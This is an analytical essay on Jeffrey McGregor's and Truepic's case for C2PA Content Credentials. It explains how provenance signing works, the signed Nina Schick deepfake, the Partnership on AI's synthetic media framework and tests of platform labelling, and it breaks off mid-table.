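# Jeffrey McGregor on labelling AI-generated media

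## McGregor's argument and the signing technology it rests on

Jeffrey McGregor is the chief executive of Truepic, a company that sells software for proving where photos and videos come from. He argues that synthetic media (images, video or audio that AI has generated or modified) should carry labels that anyone can verify, and that authentic photos and videos should carry them too. These labels would rest on provenance, the record of who or what made a file, when, and what edits have been made since.

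In an early interview with Kaptur, a website about visual technology, McGregor said he ran a mobile payments start-up called Dash until its sale in 2016, then joined Truepic's founder, Craig Stack. He described Truepic at that stage as a "digital notary" for images. Its software certified phone photos as unaltered, and its customers included insurers checking claims. Truepic was therefore authenticating real photographs well before generative AI became widely used.

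In February 2021 Truepic, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Microsoft founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open technical standard for attaching signed provenance records to files. These records are publicly known as Content Credentials. In its founding announcement, C2PA (2021) quoted McGregor calling provenance "the only viable, scalable long-term solution" to restoring trust in what people see online.

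McGregor also earns money from signing. The standard is free, but companies that adopt it need signing software and certificates, and Truepic sells both. Truepic's *C2PA Signing Toolkit* comes with the company's own certificate service, and Truepic's *The only way for scaled enterprises to get C2PA certificates* promises large customers that a public checking tool will show no warning on their files. Truepic's *Our story* lists Adobe and Sony among the company's investors, and both sit on C2PA's steering committee. The increase in signing that McGregor calls for would expand the market for his own product. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to check his claims about cost and readiness against other people's.

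### How signing works

Suppose a camera takes a photograph at 14:05 with just four grey pixels, whose brightness values are 200, 200, 60 and 60. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the camera first writes a set of statements about the file, such as the camera model and the time. These must include a hash of the image.

A hash is a number that a fixed recipe computes from a file's data. C2PA uses standard recipes such as SHA-256, which produces numbers almost 80 digits long. A toy recipe for four pixels starts with a total of zero. For each pixel value, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the value, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The hash of the four pixels is 8,952.

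The camera puts that number into the record next to the time (1405) and then hashes the record by the same recipe, which gives 9,646. This second hash is what it signs. A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. In RSA, one common signature scheme, signing means raising the hash to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by a public number. With 7,467 as the secret power and 11,413 as the public number, the signature is 6,297. Anyone can check this without knowing the secret: cube 6,297, divide by 11,413, and the remainder is 9,646 again. (Real keys run to hundreds of digits, so that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. With numbers this small, anybody could.)

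A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the record. A certificate, a document from a trusted issuer, ties that key to a named organisation or device. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a bank's site belongs to the bank, and C2PA (2025) points to more than 30 years of such use. C2PA keeps a Trust List of approved issuers. Certificates expire, so the signer can also get a time stamp from a second trusted service to keep the signature valid afterwards.

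The record usually travels inside the file. A viewer's software recomputes both hashes, checks the signature, and looks up the certificate's issuer on the Trust List. Suppose someone brightens the first pixel by a single step, from 200 to 201:

| | As signed | One pixel changed | Pixel changed and record rewritten to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the pixels | 8,952 | 8,824 | 8,824 |
| Pixel hash in the record | 8,952 | 8,952 | 8,824 |
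| Hash of the record | 9,646 | 9,646 | 5,678 |
| Hash recovered from the signature | 9,646 | 9,646 | 9,646 |
| Result | Valid | Pixels don't match the record | Record doesn't match the signature |

The forger would need the private key to restore the match in the last column. Innocent changes also break the match, including the recompression that happens when someone uploads a photo to a social network. Editing software that supports the standard avoids this problem by adding a new signed record that lists the edit and keeps the earlier record as history.

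### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves who signed the file and that the signed material has not changed since. But according to IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news media, only hardware and software products can now sign the main record. The coalition removed named people from its core specification in January 2024. A publisher that wants its name on a picture adds a further statement, signed with a separate certificate.

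The signature does not prove that the signer told the truth. C2PA says in its own explainer that provenance alone cannot show whether content is accurate. For *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, Kate Kaye interviewed people who had tested the standard, and critics pointed to validly signed forgeries of driving licences and pregnancy tests. One of the standard's drafters replied that most such tests exposed faulty products, possibly built on old versions, rather than flaws in the specification. That may be right about the forgeries, but it doesn't address genuine pictures presented in a false context. The human rights group WITNESS reported that this was the most common kind of falsified content in its own verification work. WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) gives the example of a picture of a flooded McDonald's that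 went viral as a scene from Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The picture was real, but it showed an art installation from 2009. It would have passed a signature check, although a signed date could have shown anyone who looked that the caption was false.

### Signing, watermarking and detection

The signed record is stored alongside the pixels, so anyone can strip it out, and many platforms routinely do so on upload. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound and designed to survive copying and compression. C2PA uses watermarks as a backup. If the record is lost, software can use an identifier in the watermark to look up a stored copy.

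Truepic has been skeptical of watermarks as a solution by themselves. In a statement to the *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Truepic's executive vice president, Ibrahim (2023), argued that they work only in closed systems. If a company keeps its decoder secret, nobody else can read the mark, and if it publishes the decoder, bad actors can add or remove marks. IPTC agrees that this is a problem and adds that every current method sometimes misses a mark or finds one that isn't there. The industry has ended up using watermarks together with signed credentials. Google puts signed credentials and its SynthID watermark on images from its Gemini model, and OpenAI has announced that it will do the same.

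Detection means examining a file for traces of generation or editing, such as inconsistent noise. Unlike signing and watermarking, it does not need the cooperation of whoever made the file. C2PA software does not perform detection, so if the maker of a fake attached nothing to it, a C2PA check returns no information.

### The 2023 argument

McGregor laid out his case the week Truepic released a signed deepfake of the writer Nina Schick (a deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not). Hendrix (2023) interviewed him and Mounir Ibrahim for Tech Policy Press in *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media*.

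McGregor started from the claim that viewers can no longer tell synthetic media from real media. Fake pictures of the Pope in a puffer jacket and of Donald Trump's arrest had just spread worldwide. McGregor explained that anyone could now use image generators and that their output had become good enough to deceive. Ibrahim was less worried about the famous cases, since people can debunk a fake Trump arrest in seconds. A fabricated clip of a local school principal making racist remarks is much harder to disprove. This seems right, but it is a problem for labelling, because the person who makes such a clip has every reason to avoid a label or remove it.

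McGregor next argued that the tools already existed and cost only "fractions and fractions of a penny per certificate". That is plausible as the price of one more signature at a company that has already installed the system, but it leaves out the cost of installation. IPTC tells news publishers that an identity certificate will cost them hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, and that most of their cost will be the work of fitting signing into the newsroom. Engineers who spoke to the World Privacy Forum also described the effort as non-trivial.

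He then said that many AI companies were willing to sign their output, partly because a signature also credits them for it. His claim has held up well for the big developers. Adobe and Microsoft were signing AI images by November 2023, and OpenAI and Google were too by July 2026. The claim is weaker for openly available models, which people can run on their own machines without signing the output. Truepic worked with Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models, to offer credentials to the models' users, who can decline them.

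McGregor said creators who wanted to be transparent were "being blocked from transparency" by platforms that were slow or unwilling to adopt a standard, and he thought some of them might need legislative pressure. No major video player displayed the credentials at the time, and he told Hendrix that the platforms and browser companies were not involved in C2PA. (Twitter had joined in 2021, though it is not on the current steering committee.) According to the coalition's news page, C2PA announced Google, Meta and Amazon as steering committee members during 2024, and TikTok in July 2026. Joining the committee is much easier than showing users the labels, and viewers may not respond to the labels they see.

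McGregor's remaining premise was that fakes, as they spread, will "also discredit real content", until people lose any shared sense of what is real. WITNESS had already documented an example in Muhammad Najem, a 15-year-old in Syria who had been accused on Twitter of lying about his location. He began recording with Truepic's app so that others could verify when and where he filmed, and Al Jazeera and other networks then carried one of his videos.

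This worry takes McGregor's argument well beyond AI. He told Hendrix that "every piece of content generated on the internet should be signed", which would include ordinary photographs. Since deceivers won't label their fakes, a missing label can suggest a fake only if nearly all honest files have one. But that would put pressure on honest people whose files have no label.

### Should every file carry a signature?

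WITNESS saw this problem before C2PA existed. For its 2019 report, it interviewed 21 developers, academics and practitioners, and it accepted that tools like Truepic's were valuable to activists. But it worried that once people expected every file to have a tick, those with old phones, poor connections or modified operating systems might be unable to produce one. Access was also uneven. One company was building authentication into police body cameras in the United States, so an officer's footage would carry proof that a protester's could not. WITNESS quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's demand that verification be "a choice, not an obligation".

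Its other concern was surveillance. Colour printers put nearly invisible yellow dots on each page, which helped identify Reality Winner as the source of a leaked US intelligence document in 2017. Signed metadata could expose a photographer in the same way. The signature that authenticates a video of a politician taking a bribe could also lead a corrupt police officer to the person who filmed it. Human rights advocates in Yemen who used the documentation app Tella feared this enough to turn its metadata off completely.

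The World Privacy Forum, whose research ran to June 2025, found that similar risks remain in the C2PA standard. The records can hold GPS coordinates, exact times and device details. Creators can redact some of this, but not the list of edits, and redaction leaves a visible trace. C2PA's own study of possible harms includes a scenario in which a government issues signing certificates to its citizens and uses them to persecute journalists. Moving personal identity out of the core standard reduces that danger, but a separate specification now lets people add it back.

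The Forum also criticised how little the public could learn about who got onto the Trust List, which matters because a signature from an unlisted issuer can trigger a warning. C2PA has since partly addressed this by publishing the requirements for its approval programme and freezing the old interim list on January 1, 2026 in favour of an official one.

Ibrahim told the senators that Truepic does not want credentials to be the default for real photographs, and that creators should be able to switch them on or off and control what goes in them. This is hard to reconcile with McGregor's phrase "every piece of content" from seven months earlier, unless he meant that every creator should have the option. WITNESS reported in 2019 that Truepic's app kept images private until the user chose to share them, let users blur or withhold their location, and did not record a device fingerprint that could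 identify the phone.

I think the reply mostly answers the concern about surveillance, at least when the software honours the user's choice and the user makes no mistakes under pressure.

An opt-in rule does much less about exclusion, because it governs what the photographer does, while the harm WITNESS described comes from what viewers conclude when a label is missing. C2PA says it does not intend to create a two-tier system, yet it answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials. IPTC goes further and hopes that a missing record will in future be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. If that happens, photographers who opt out will risk having their work distrusted, however carefully Truepic designs its switch.

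News organisations can reduce the trade-off. IPTC recommends that they strip all existing provenance from a picture before publication and sign it in their own name, partly because few tools yet handle redaction well. A source can then stay anonymous to the public while the publisher vouches for the image. This protects people who can reach a newsroom that they trust and that is willing to take the footage.

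## The signed deepfake of Nina Schick, April 2023

On 4 April 2023 Truepic released "Mirror of Reflection", a video in which a synthetic version of Nina Schick talks about no longer being able to rely on our senses. Schick, who wrote a book on deepfakes and advises companies on generative AI, took part willingly. Revel.ai, an Amsterdam studio that makes hyperrealistic synthetic people for films and commercials, generated the video, and Truepic supplied the signing tools. Truepic's *First Digitally Transparent “Deepfake” Video Charts Path to More Authentic Internet* (2023) presented the video as proof that AI companies could now mark their output at the moment they created it. The video was McGregor's main evidence for his claim that labelling tools already existed.

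### Making and labelling the video

The synthetic Schick asks what happens when people can no longer trust what they see and hear, then turns into a different person. *Deepfake Video Showcases Authenticating Watermark and Warns Against Synthetic Media’s Disinformation Power* (2023), published by the trade site Voicebot, quoted much of the script. The mark was technically a digital signature, not a watermark. When Truepic (2024) announced the film's Webby Award nomination, Revel.ai's creative director, Bob de Jong, said the film drew on Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners mistake shadows for real things.

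Truepic's *What happens if real is actually fake?* breaks the production into four steps:

1. The team filmed Schick in a studio from all angles.
2. Revel.ai trained an AI model of her on the recordings until, by Truepic's account, nobody could distinguish the output from the real Schick.
3. The partners signed the finished video as an AI generation and added a time stamp.
4. They published it with a display that let viewers open the signed record.

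The first two steps took most of the effort. Truepic wrote in *From ‘Mirror of Reflection’ to AI slop* (2025) that the whole job took several months. De Jong rented a studio in Amsterdam, Schick travelled there for hours of photography and voice recording, and the team then spent weeks training and refining the model.

McGregor told Hendrix that an eye icon sat in the top right corner of the video, and that hovering over it opened a small panel showing that the video contained AI-generated content, that Revel.ai had created it, and the date of creation. (Truepic's page now uses the letters "cr" instead of the eye.) The panel didn't show which parts Revel.ai had generated, or that Schick had agreed to appear. A studio could truthfully give the same three facts about a deepfake of someone who had never consented. In the same interview, McGregor named non-consensual deepfake pornography as one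 of his worries. A label like this would do little about it, since the victim suffers even when every viewer knows the video is fake.

Truepic used a separate certificate for each file it signed. McGregor explained that if anyone changed the video afterwards, the signature would break and "you no longer get the eye". This is a weak warning, because an altered copy without the icon looks like the many videos that never had one. Only someone who knew to expect the icon, or who ran the file through a checking tool, would learn that anything was wrong.

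The icon also needed software that could show it. McGregor admitted to Hendrix that video players had not yet adopted the standard, though several C2PA members were working on it. Truepic provided an embed code that other websites could paste into a page to show the video with its label. Viewers in April 2023 depended on this embed, although Truepic advertised the marking as working across "any compliant platform, editing service, website, or browser". Anyone who watched a copy in an ordinary player would have seen a convincing fake of Schick without the label.

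### The claim of "100% certainty"

McGregor told Hendrix that consumers could "now stop guessing" whether something was a deepfake. Truepic goes further on its page about the video, promising that the world can know "with 100% certainty that this video is AI-generated". A signature can't support that claim. Further down the page, Truepic says more accurately that signing proves which entity created each version of a file and that nobody has edited it since.

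C2PA's standard has a field for recording that an AI system performed an action, such as creating an image. The signer's software fills in the field, and a valid signature doesn't show that the entry is true. In *Content Credentials* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts described the metadata as "claims about the content by some entity who verifiably signs those claims".

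The signature on "Mirror of Reflection" shows that Revel.ai declared this exact file to be AI-generated. It doesn't show that the declaration is true, but Revel.ai is easy to believe here. The studio had no reason to lie about work it wanted to show off, Schick publicly confirmed that the woman on screen was synthetic, and Truepic published pictures of the filming. A viewer can be almost certain that the video is AI-generated, but mostly because of evidence outside the file.

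The difference matters when the signer has a reason to lie. If a genuine video showed a politician taking a bribe, an ally with a signing certificate could sign a copy as AI-generated, and the signature would be valid. Viewers who had learned to treat such a label as certain would dismiss real evidence, while viewers who looked at the signer's name might not. C2PA designed its trust model for viewers who decide what to believe partly by who signed. Truepic was more careful when it addressed politicians seven months after the release. In the *Written Statement* to the Senate, Ibrahim (2023) cited the Schick video as an example of Content Credentials in use and cautioned that credentials are "not instant indicators of truth or falsehood".

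### The Axios objection

Axios' report on the release, *A convincing AI-made video that tells on itself*, raised a harder problem for McGregor. Axios objected that labelling synthetic content doesn't help if most genuine video has no label. People mainly want to know that real content is real, and labels on some of the fakes don't tell them that.

To assess the objection, suppose a website hosts 1,000 videos, 900 real and 100 fake. Fifty of the fakes come from honest studios that will label them, and the other 50 come from deceivers who won't.

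| | Nobody labels | Honest studios label their fakes | 90% of real videos also have labels | 99% of real videos also have labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos without a label | 900 | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Fakes without a label | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that an unlabelled video is fake | 10% | 5% | 36% | 85% |

The honest studios' labels halve the risk among unlabelled videos, but only by removing fakes that weren't meant to deceive. All 50 deceptive fakes remain, and viewers are no better at spotting them. Even when 90% of real videos are labelled, nearly two-thirds of the unlabelled ones are real, so a viewer who rejected every unlabelled video would lose 90 real videos to avoid 50 fakes.

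McGregor replied that labels on synthetic content can educate consumers and give other good actors a reason to follow. He told Axios that people were starting to treat labelling as best practice, partly because they feared regulation. But he also acknowledged that most content needs transparent labels if they are to minimise the harm from deepfakes, which concedes most of the objection. His point about good actors is reasonably plausible, since companies do copy each other's practices, but in the table it only moves the site from the first column to the second. Releasing one video can't show that viewers learn anything from its label.

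McGregor did not give Axios a better defence of labelling fakes that were never meant to deceive, which is that people often repost a joke or an advertisement without its context, and strangers then take it for real. A label that stayed with the file would correct that mistake, but it would not survive a repost on platforms that strip the record.

McGregor ended with broader advice: "You should not trust digital video at this point." Axios took this to mean that people should be suspicious of any video without proof of where it came from. C2PA, by contrast, answered "No" in an early edition of its explainer to the question of whether people should distrust unlabelled media, though the current edition's answer is "Maybe". The "No" seems closer to right for April 2023, because almost no genuine footage had a label then and distrusting unlabelled video would have meant distrusting nearly all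 video. McGregor may have meant only that viewers should be cautious, which is sensible advice with or without labels.

### What willing participants can show

Everyone involved in "Mirror of Reflection" wanted the audience to know that it was fake. The partners signed a studio-quality video and displayed a readable label on a web page, which is enough for an engineering demonstration and supports McGregor's claim that the technology was ready. But the demonstration isn't evidence about people who want to deceive, since they would avoid the label or remove it. One way to test the label against them would be to give a team the signed file, ask them to pass it off as real, and count how many viewers they fooled.

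The argument that voluntary labelling could make a meaningful difference no longer holds, though it was plausible in 2023. A deepfake this good then took a skilled studio months of work, so few people could make one, and many of them had clients and reputations to protect. If most of those studios had signed their work, labels would have covered a large share of the most convincing fakes. In its 2025 look back, Truepic reported making a similar and equally lifelike video in ten minutes, for free, with public tools and an uploaded picture. The company also conceded that most AI platforms had not adopted responsible labelling and "may never do so".

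Schick had very probably been advising Truepic since well before the video, so she was not an independent endorser either. "It's time to sign all digital content!" she said in the April release, where Truepic introduced her as an author and generative AI expert without mentioning any earlier tie to the company. Champions Speakers' *Nina Schick*, a speakers' agency profile, dates her role as "Industry Advisor for Truepic" to 2021. A second agency's biography from the month after the release, Worldwide Speakers Group's *Nina Schick* (2023), also lists Truepic among the companies she advises. Truepic (2023) named her among its advisers on 18 October 2023, when it announced that Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, had joined its advisory board.

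She may also have a financial stake in Truepic. On the *Advisory Portfolio* page of her website, Schick describes "active advisory and equity positions" with a group of firms that includes Truepic, but she doesn't specify which involve equity or when each began. These ties don't affect the signature or make the video any less synthetic, but Truepic should have told readers that the expert praising its product was also its adviser, since it was asking the public to care about where content comes from.

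### Two follow-ups

Truepic's *Enabling ethical AI research through provenance disclosure* describes how the company next worked with the Affective Computing group at the MIT Media Lab to add signed provenance to more than 30 deepfake videos that the group had shown to participants in an experiment. The researchers had to mislead the participants briefly, and afterwards used the provenance records to explain what the participants had really been watching. One sample label, on a scene from a news broadcast, lists the MIT Media Lab as the creator and 15 May 2023 as the date.

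Labels suit this job much better than they suit the open internet. The maker is honest, the audience is known, and the researchers can make sure that every participant sees the label. The signature also gives the laboratory some protection if a clip leaks and circulates as real news, because the researchers can produce the signed original to show that it came from them, even if the leaked copy has lost its record. The project did not test whether a label stops people from believing a fake, because the researchers used the labels to explain the videos after participants had watched them.

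The second follow-up dealt with the loss of the record. On 5 October 2023 Truepic (2023) announced two demonstrations on Hugging Face. One signed images from several text-to-image models as soon as the models produced them, and displayed the details in an overlay. The other, which Truepic called experimental, also added an invisible watermark from the watermarking company Steg.AI to each signed image. If an image lost its credentials, software could use the watermark to retrieve the earlier signed version, as Truepic's *Open source attribution* explains. This was an improvement on "Mirror of Reflection", which had relied on an intact file and a suitable player, though Truepic demonstrated it on still images, not video.

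The watermark helps when a platform strips the record or a user compresses the image. It helps much less against someone who doesn't want their images marked. Hugging Face's *AI Watermarking 101* (2024) points out that removing the watermarking step is "trivial" when the image generator's code is open. A deceiver can delete that step before making any images, leaving no watermark to recover.

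## Truepic and the Partnership on AI's synthetic media framework

Truepic made its 2023 demonstrations with partners who wanted their files labelled. On the open internet, a label also depends on the companies that build AI tools, the studios that use them and the platforms that show the results. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities, charities and news organisations, wrote a framework to get toolmakers, studios and platforms to follow the same practices.

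### Who joined, and when

The Partnership published the framework on 27 February 2023, after a year of drafting with more than 50 organisations. Its announcement, *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, named ten launch partners: Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and WITNESS. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined over the following months. *PAI Welcomes Diverse Cohort of Partners to Synthetic Media Framework* then announced five more supporters, bringing the total to 18: Truepic, Code for Africa, the technology nonprofit Meedan, the child safety nonprofit Thorn and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

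Truepic made its own announcement on 26 September 2023. On its website, Truepic (2023) wrote that it was joining "as a partner" alongside the other four. The syndicated copy, MarTech Series' *Truepic Joins Partnership on AI's Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*, uses "launch partner" instead and leaves out Stanford. The website version is correct, since Truepic joined seven months after the launch.

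McGregor said in the announcement that Truepic had long believed "secure media provenance is the best way to ensure transparency online", and he called joining "a natural progression" of the company's work. He expected the framework to keep guiding good practice and policy. The announcement also listed the framework's core principles as transparency, disclosure and consent. McGregor's statement covers the first two, which Truepic's products serve, but doesn't mention consent.

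### One video, three sets of duties

The framework distinguishes two ways of revealing that media is synthetic. Direct disclosure is a notice that the viewer sees or hears, such as a label or disclaimer. Indirect disclosure is a signal embedded in the file for software to read, such as a signed C2PA record. A platform can combine the two by having its software read the signed record and then display a label. *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* classes watermarking as direct disclosure, presumably meaning visible watermarks, since it lists hidden ones as indirect.

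Suppose a mayor who speaks only English wants to tell Polish-speaking residents about a change to rubbish collection. A studio uses an AI dubbing tool to give the mayor a Polish voice and matching lip movements, then uploads the one-minute video to a social media platform.

The toolmaker is a builder under the framework. It should do its best to embed an indirect signal, for example by having the tool sign every video it exports. It should also give the studio a way to add a visible label, publish rules on acceptable use, and take steps to make its output as easy as possible for forensic software to detect.

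The studio is a creator. It should disclose the synthetic parts, especially if viewers would understand the video differently without knowing about them. Residents might otherwise believe that the mayor speaks Polish, so a caption saying that AI generated the voice would be enough. The studio should also be open about how it obtained the mayor's informed consent. (The label on the Nina Schick video did not mention her consent, although the framework makes an exception for reasonable artistic uses that might have covered it.)

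As a distributor, the platform should disclose synthetic content that it confidently detects, which is easy if the signed record arrives intact. It should also explain to users what kinds of synthetic media it allows. A television station that put the video in its news bulletin would have stricter duties. It would need to make sure that the studio and the mayor had both consented to the broadcast, and label the video so clearly that no reasonable viewer could take it for real.

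Suppose someone downloads the video, strips out the record and changes the audio so that the mayor gives the wrong date for an election. This person does not intend to follow the duties for creators. The toolmaker's signal is gone, unless the toolmaker also embedded a watermark that survived. That leaves the platform, which should look for harmful fakes using technical methods, user reports and staff, and label, demote or remove them.

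The framework therefore depends most on platforms in the cases where deception does the most damage. Yet it does not plainly instruct platforms to keep the signed record when a user uploads a file, and McGregor had complained in April about their failure to do so. Its closest provision is a duty on builders, including social media platforms, to take steps towards technologies that "retain durable disclosure".

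Six weeks after Truepic joined, Ibrahim cited the framework to a House subcommittee, saying that the Partnership had recognised C2PA as "one of the lead disclosure mechanisms for generative AI", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024). This reading is generous. The framework names no other standard, but it mentions C2PA only as an example and doesn't rank the methods it lists.

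### What supporters commit to

Supporters agreed to take part in a discussion group, attend one or two meetings during 2023, and contribute a case study each year on how the framework applied to their work. The Partnership does not audit or certify them, and it likens the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws. Truepic described a more ambitious commitment in its announcement, saying that supporters would develop, create, share and identify synthetic media responsibly. The framework sets no penalty for supporters that fail to do so.

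The case studies are the closest thing to a check, but a weak one, because most supporters describe their own conduct. The Partnership's website lists only one case from each of the 18, although the original commitment was to one a year. Claire Leibowicz, who led the Partnership's work on media integrity, defended the arrangement in *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, an interview with the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that Adobe launched. She said the Partnership had required every supporter to submit a case, and that Meta, Google and OpenAI had referred to the framework when developing their own policies. The framework probably did influence those policies, but a company can refer to guidelines and still skip the inconvenient ones.

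### Truepic's case study: photographs from Ukraine

Partnership on AI (2024) released Truepic's case study on 19 November 2024, together with cases from Meta, Microsoft, Thorn and researchers at Stanford. Truepic's case was about authentic photographs. Thorn and the Stanford researchers examined AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and Meta described how it had changed its AI labels after users complained.

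The case was Project Providence, which Truepic and Microsoft had announced on 27 March 2023, eight days before the Schick video came out. Its first users worked with Anti-Corruption Headquarters, a Ukrainian campaign group. They photographed damage to cultural sites and infrastructure in and around Kyiv, Kharkiv, Chernihiv, Mykolaiv and Sumy, under a programme funded by the US Agency for International Development. Truepic (2023) said the pictures were meant to support accountability, advocacy and reconstruction.

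A documenter photographed a damaged building through an app containing Truepic's camera software. The software signed the picture at capture, along with the date, time, location and source, because a signature added later can't rule out earlier edits. Microsoft's cloud stored the file and preserved the record, so anyone viewing the picture later could see those details and check for changes. The project used the C2PA standard, so an investigator could in principle check the files with another company's software. PetaPixel's *Truepic and Microsoft are Piloting a New Cloud-Based Photo Authentication Platform* (2023) welcomed the use of C2PA because it meant Truepic wasn't creating a competing standard.

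The Partnership's summary of the case, *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*, credits the project with documenting "over 500 attacks in Ukraine". A year earlier, Ibrahim had given senators a figure of more than 600 cultural heritage sites. The two numbers may both be right, since one attack can damage several sites, but neither source explains its counting method.

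Ibrahim also told the senators that, according to Anti-Corruption Headquarters, Ukrainian prosecutors had opened at least ten investigations using the pictures. This is the best evidence that the signatures were useful, although it is the group's own claim, passed on by its supplier. Investigations are also an early stage, and only a contested trial would show whether judges give a signed photograph more weight than an unsigned one whose photographer testifies.

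A signed picture can establish that a church in Kharkiv had no roof on a given afternoon, but not who destroyed the roof. Someone also has to reach the building with the app, which is often impossible in a war. Anti-Corruption Headquarters' *The struggle to preserve the historical memory of Ukraine* reported 34 damaged sites in Luhansk region, all of them in occupied territory or areas of fighting. Evidence from such places will mostly come from satellites or from residents' phones without the app.

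Truepic had an obvious alternative to this case for a framework about synthetic media. On the day the Partnership released the case study, Ibrahim (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, told a Senate subcommittee that Truepic's certificates backed the signatures on images from OpenAI's ChatGPT. But OpenAI had already submitted a case on labelling its DALL-E images that March, which may be why Truepic chose a different one.

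The reason Truepic wanted to stress, according to the case summary, is that authentic media needs disclosure as much as synthetic media does. McGregor had made this argument when the project began. He warned of the "Liar's Dividend", the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake, and said Project Providence was helping to protect the Ukrainian documentation from such accusations. Ibrahim had seen the tactic as an American diplomat at the United Nations, where, he told the House subcommittee, countries regularly undermined pictures from conflict zones by calling them fake. A signature won't stop a government from making that accusation, or from claiming instead that the scene was staged, but it gives the photographer a much better answer to the charge that AI generated the picture.

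The choice also suited Truepic's business. Its original product certified real photographs, and Truepic later described a camera app it supplied for Microsoft's content integrity tools as "a natural extension" of the Ukrainian work. Signing is also much easier to defend for the Ukrainian photographs than for a deepfake, because the photographers want people to believe them and so have good reason to keep the record attached.

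### The June 2025 recommendations

The Partnership drew its conclusions from all 18 supporters' cases on 17 June 2025. In *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) grouped their recommendations under seven themes. They cautioned that the recommendations were the Partnership's own and came from a limited sample.

Two of the themes are close to McGregor's position. The first is that a bare "AI-generated" label is not enough, and that viewers should also get context such as who made the file, where it came from and what kind of AI model was involved. Leibowicz and Cardona name Content Credentials as one way to provide this. Meta had put a bare "made with AI" label on pictures whose creators had used AI only for minor changes, and Leibowicz told the Content Authenticity Initiative that the creators objected strongly. A signed list of edits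 can distinguish an AI-generated picture from a retouched photograph.

However, a list of edits doesn't show viewers which ones matter. Removing a speck of dust and removing a person from a crowd might both appear as AI edits, and a platform has to decide which deserves a warning. Leibowicz and Cardona therefore want the industry to agree on a threshold for a material edit. McGregor's 2023 argument had no such threshold, and his promise that viewers could "stop guessing" was closer to the yes-or-no label that the Partnership now considers inadequate. Ibrahim's 2024 testimony, that credentials should not be "stamps of blind trust", fits the recommendations better.

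The other shared theme is provenance for all media, including authentic material. The 2023 framework had asked this only of news organisations and similar publishers, so the Partnership had moved towards the view that McGregor already held. This supports him only modestly, because the sample was not independent of C2PA. By Ibrahim's account, at least six of the 18 supporters sat on C2PA's steering committee in November 2024: Truepic, Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and the BBC. Their experience is still valuable, but organisations that helped build a standard are likely to find uses for it.

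The Partnership's recommendations arguably go further than Truepic on this point. Truepic had told the senators that credentials on real photographs should be optional, whereas the Partnership wants all media to come with context about its origin. The Partnership adds that disclosures should preserve privacy, but it doesn't explain what should happen when a photographer declines to provide that context.

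The recommendations on consent address a harm that signing doesn't. Leibowicz and Cardona advise creators to seek consent before using a real person's likeness, even when the source material is public, and to consult relatives or advocacy groups when the person is dead, missing or vulnerable. The case from D-ID, an AI video company, concerned videos that were made with consent and digitally brought back victims of domestic violence.

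Truepic and the Partnership partly agree on media literacy. Ibrahim asked senators in both 2023 and 2024 for government help in teaching people what credentials mean. The Partnership's plans are broader, with long-running campaigns in local languages, special programmes for elderly and young people, and large studies of whether the teaching works. It reported that all of the case studies suggested disclosure fails when users don't understand it. If that is right, McGregor's 2023 claim that the tools already existed was true of the signing software but left out much of the work needed to make disclosure effective.

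The gap is widest on high-risk content. The Partnership recommends removing child sexual abuse material from training data and setting up dedicated teams to respond to it. It also wants governments to consider strict disclosure rules for synthetic media in elections. Leibowicz said in her interview that someone making abuse images won't label them, though a label could help investigators decide which images to look into first. The most useful measures therefore come before a file exists, when developers choose what to train a model on and what to prevent it from making.

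Leibowicz and Cardona also recommend that organisations publish regular compliance reports and consider outside verification for high-stakes uses. The Partnership has not made either a condition of supporting its own framework.

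## What happens to labels in use, and McGregor's turn to authentic capture

McGregor's 2023 argument depends on labels reaching viewers and on viewers acting on them. In November 2024, Truepic's Ibrahim testified to the Senate that platforms like LinkedIn, Instagram and Facebook would recognise Truepic's certificate on ChatGPT images and alert consumers that AI had made them. He also warned that files easily lose their credentials on platforms that don't support the standard. Tests in 2025 and 2026 have mostly confirmed this warning.

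### How many labels reach viewers

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed any notice, and viewers had to click through to the video's description to find it. A test of one video can't show how often this happens. Google, Meta and Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) were all on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

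Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally.

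Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten AI tools for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), uploaded them to four platforms, and looked for labels 24 hours later. Free tools could detect markings in 15 of the 17 files.

| Share of AI uploads labelled | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
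|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
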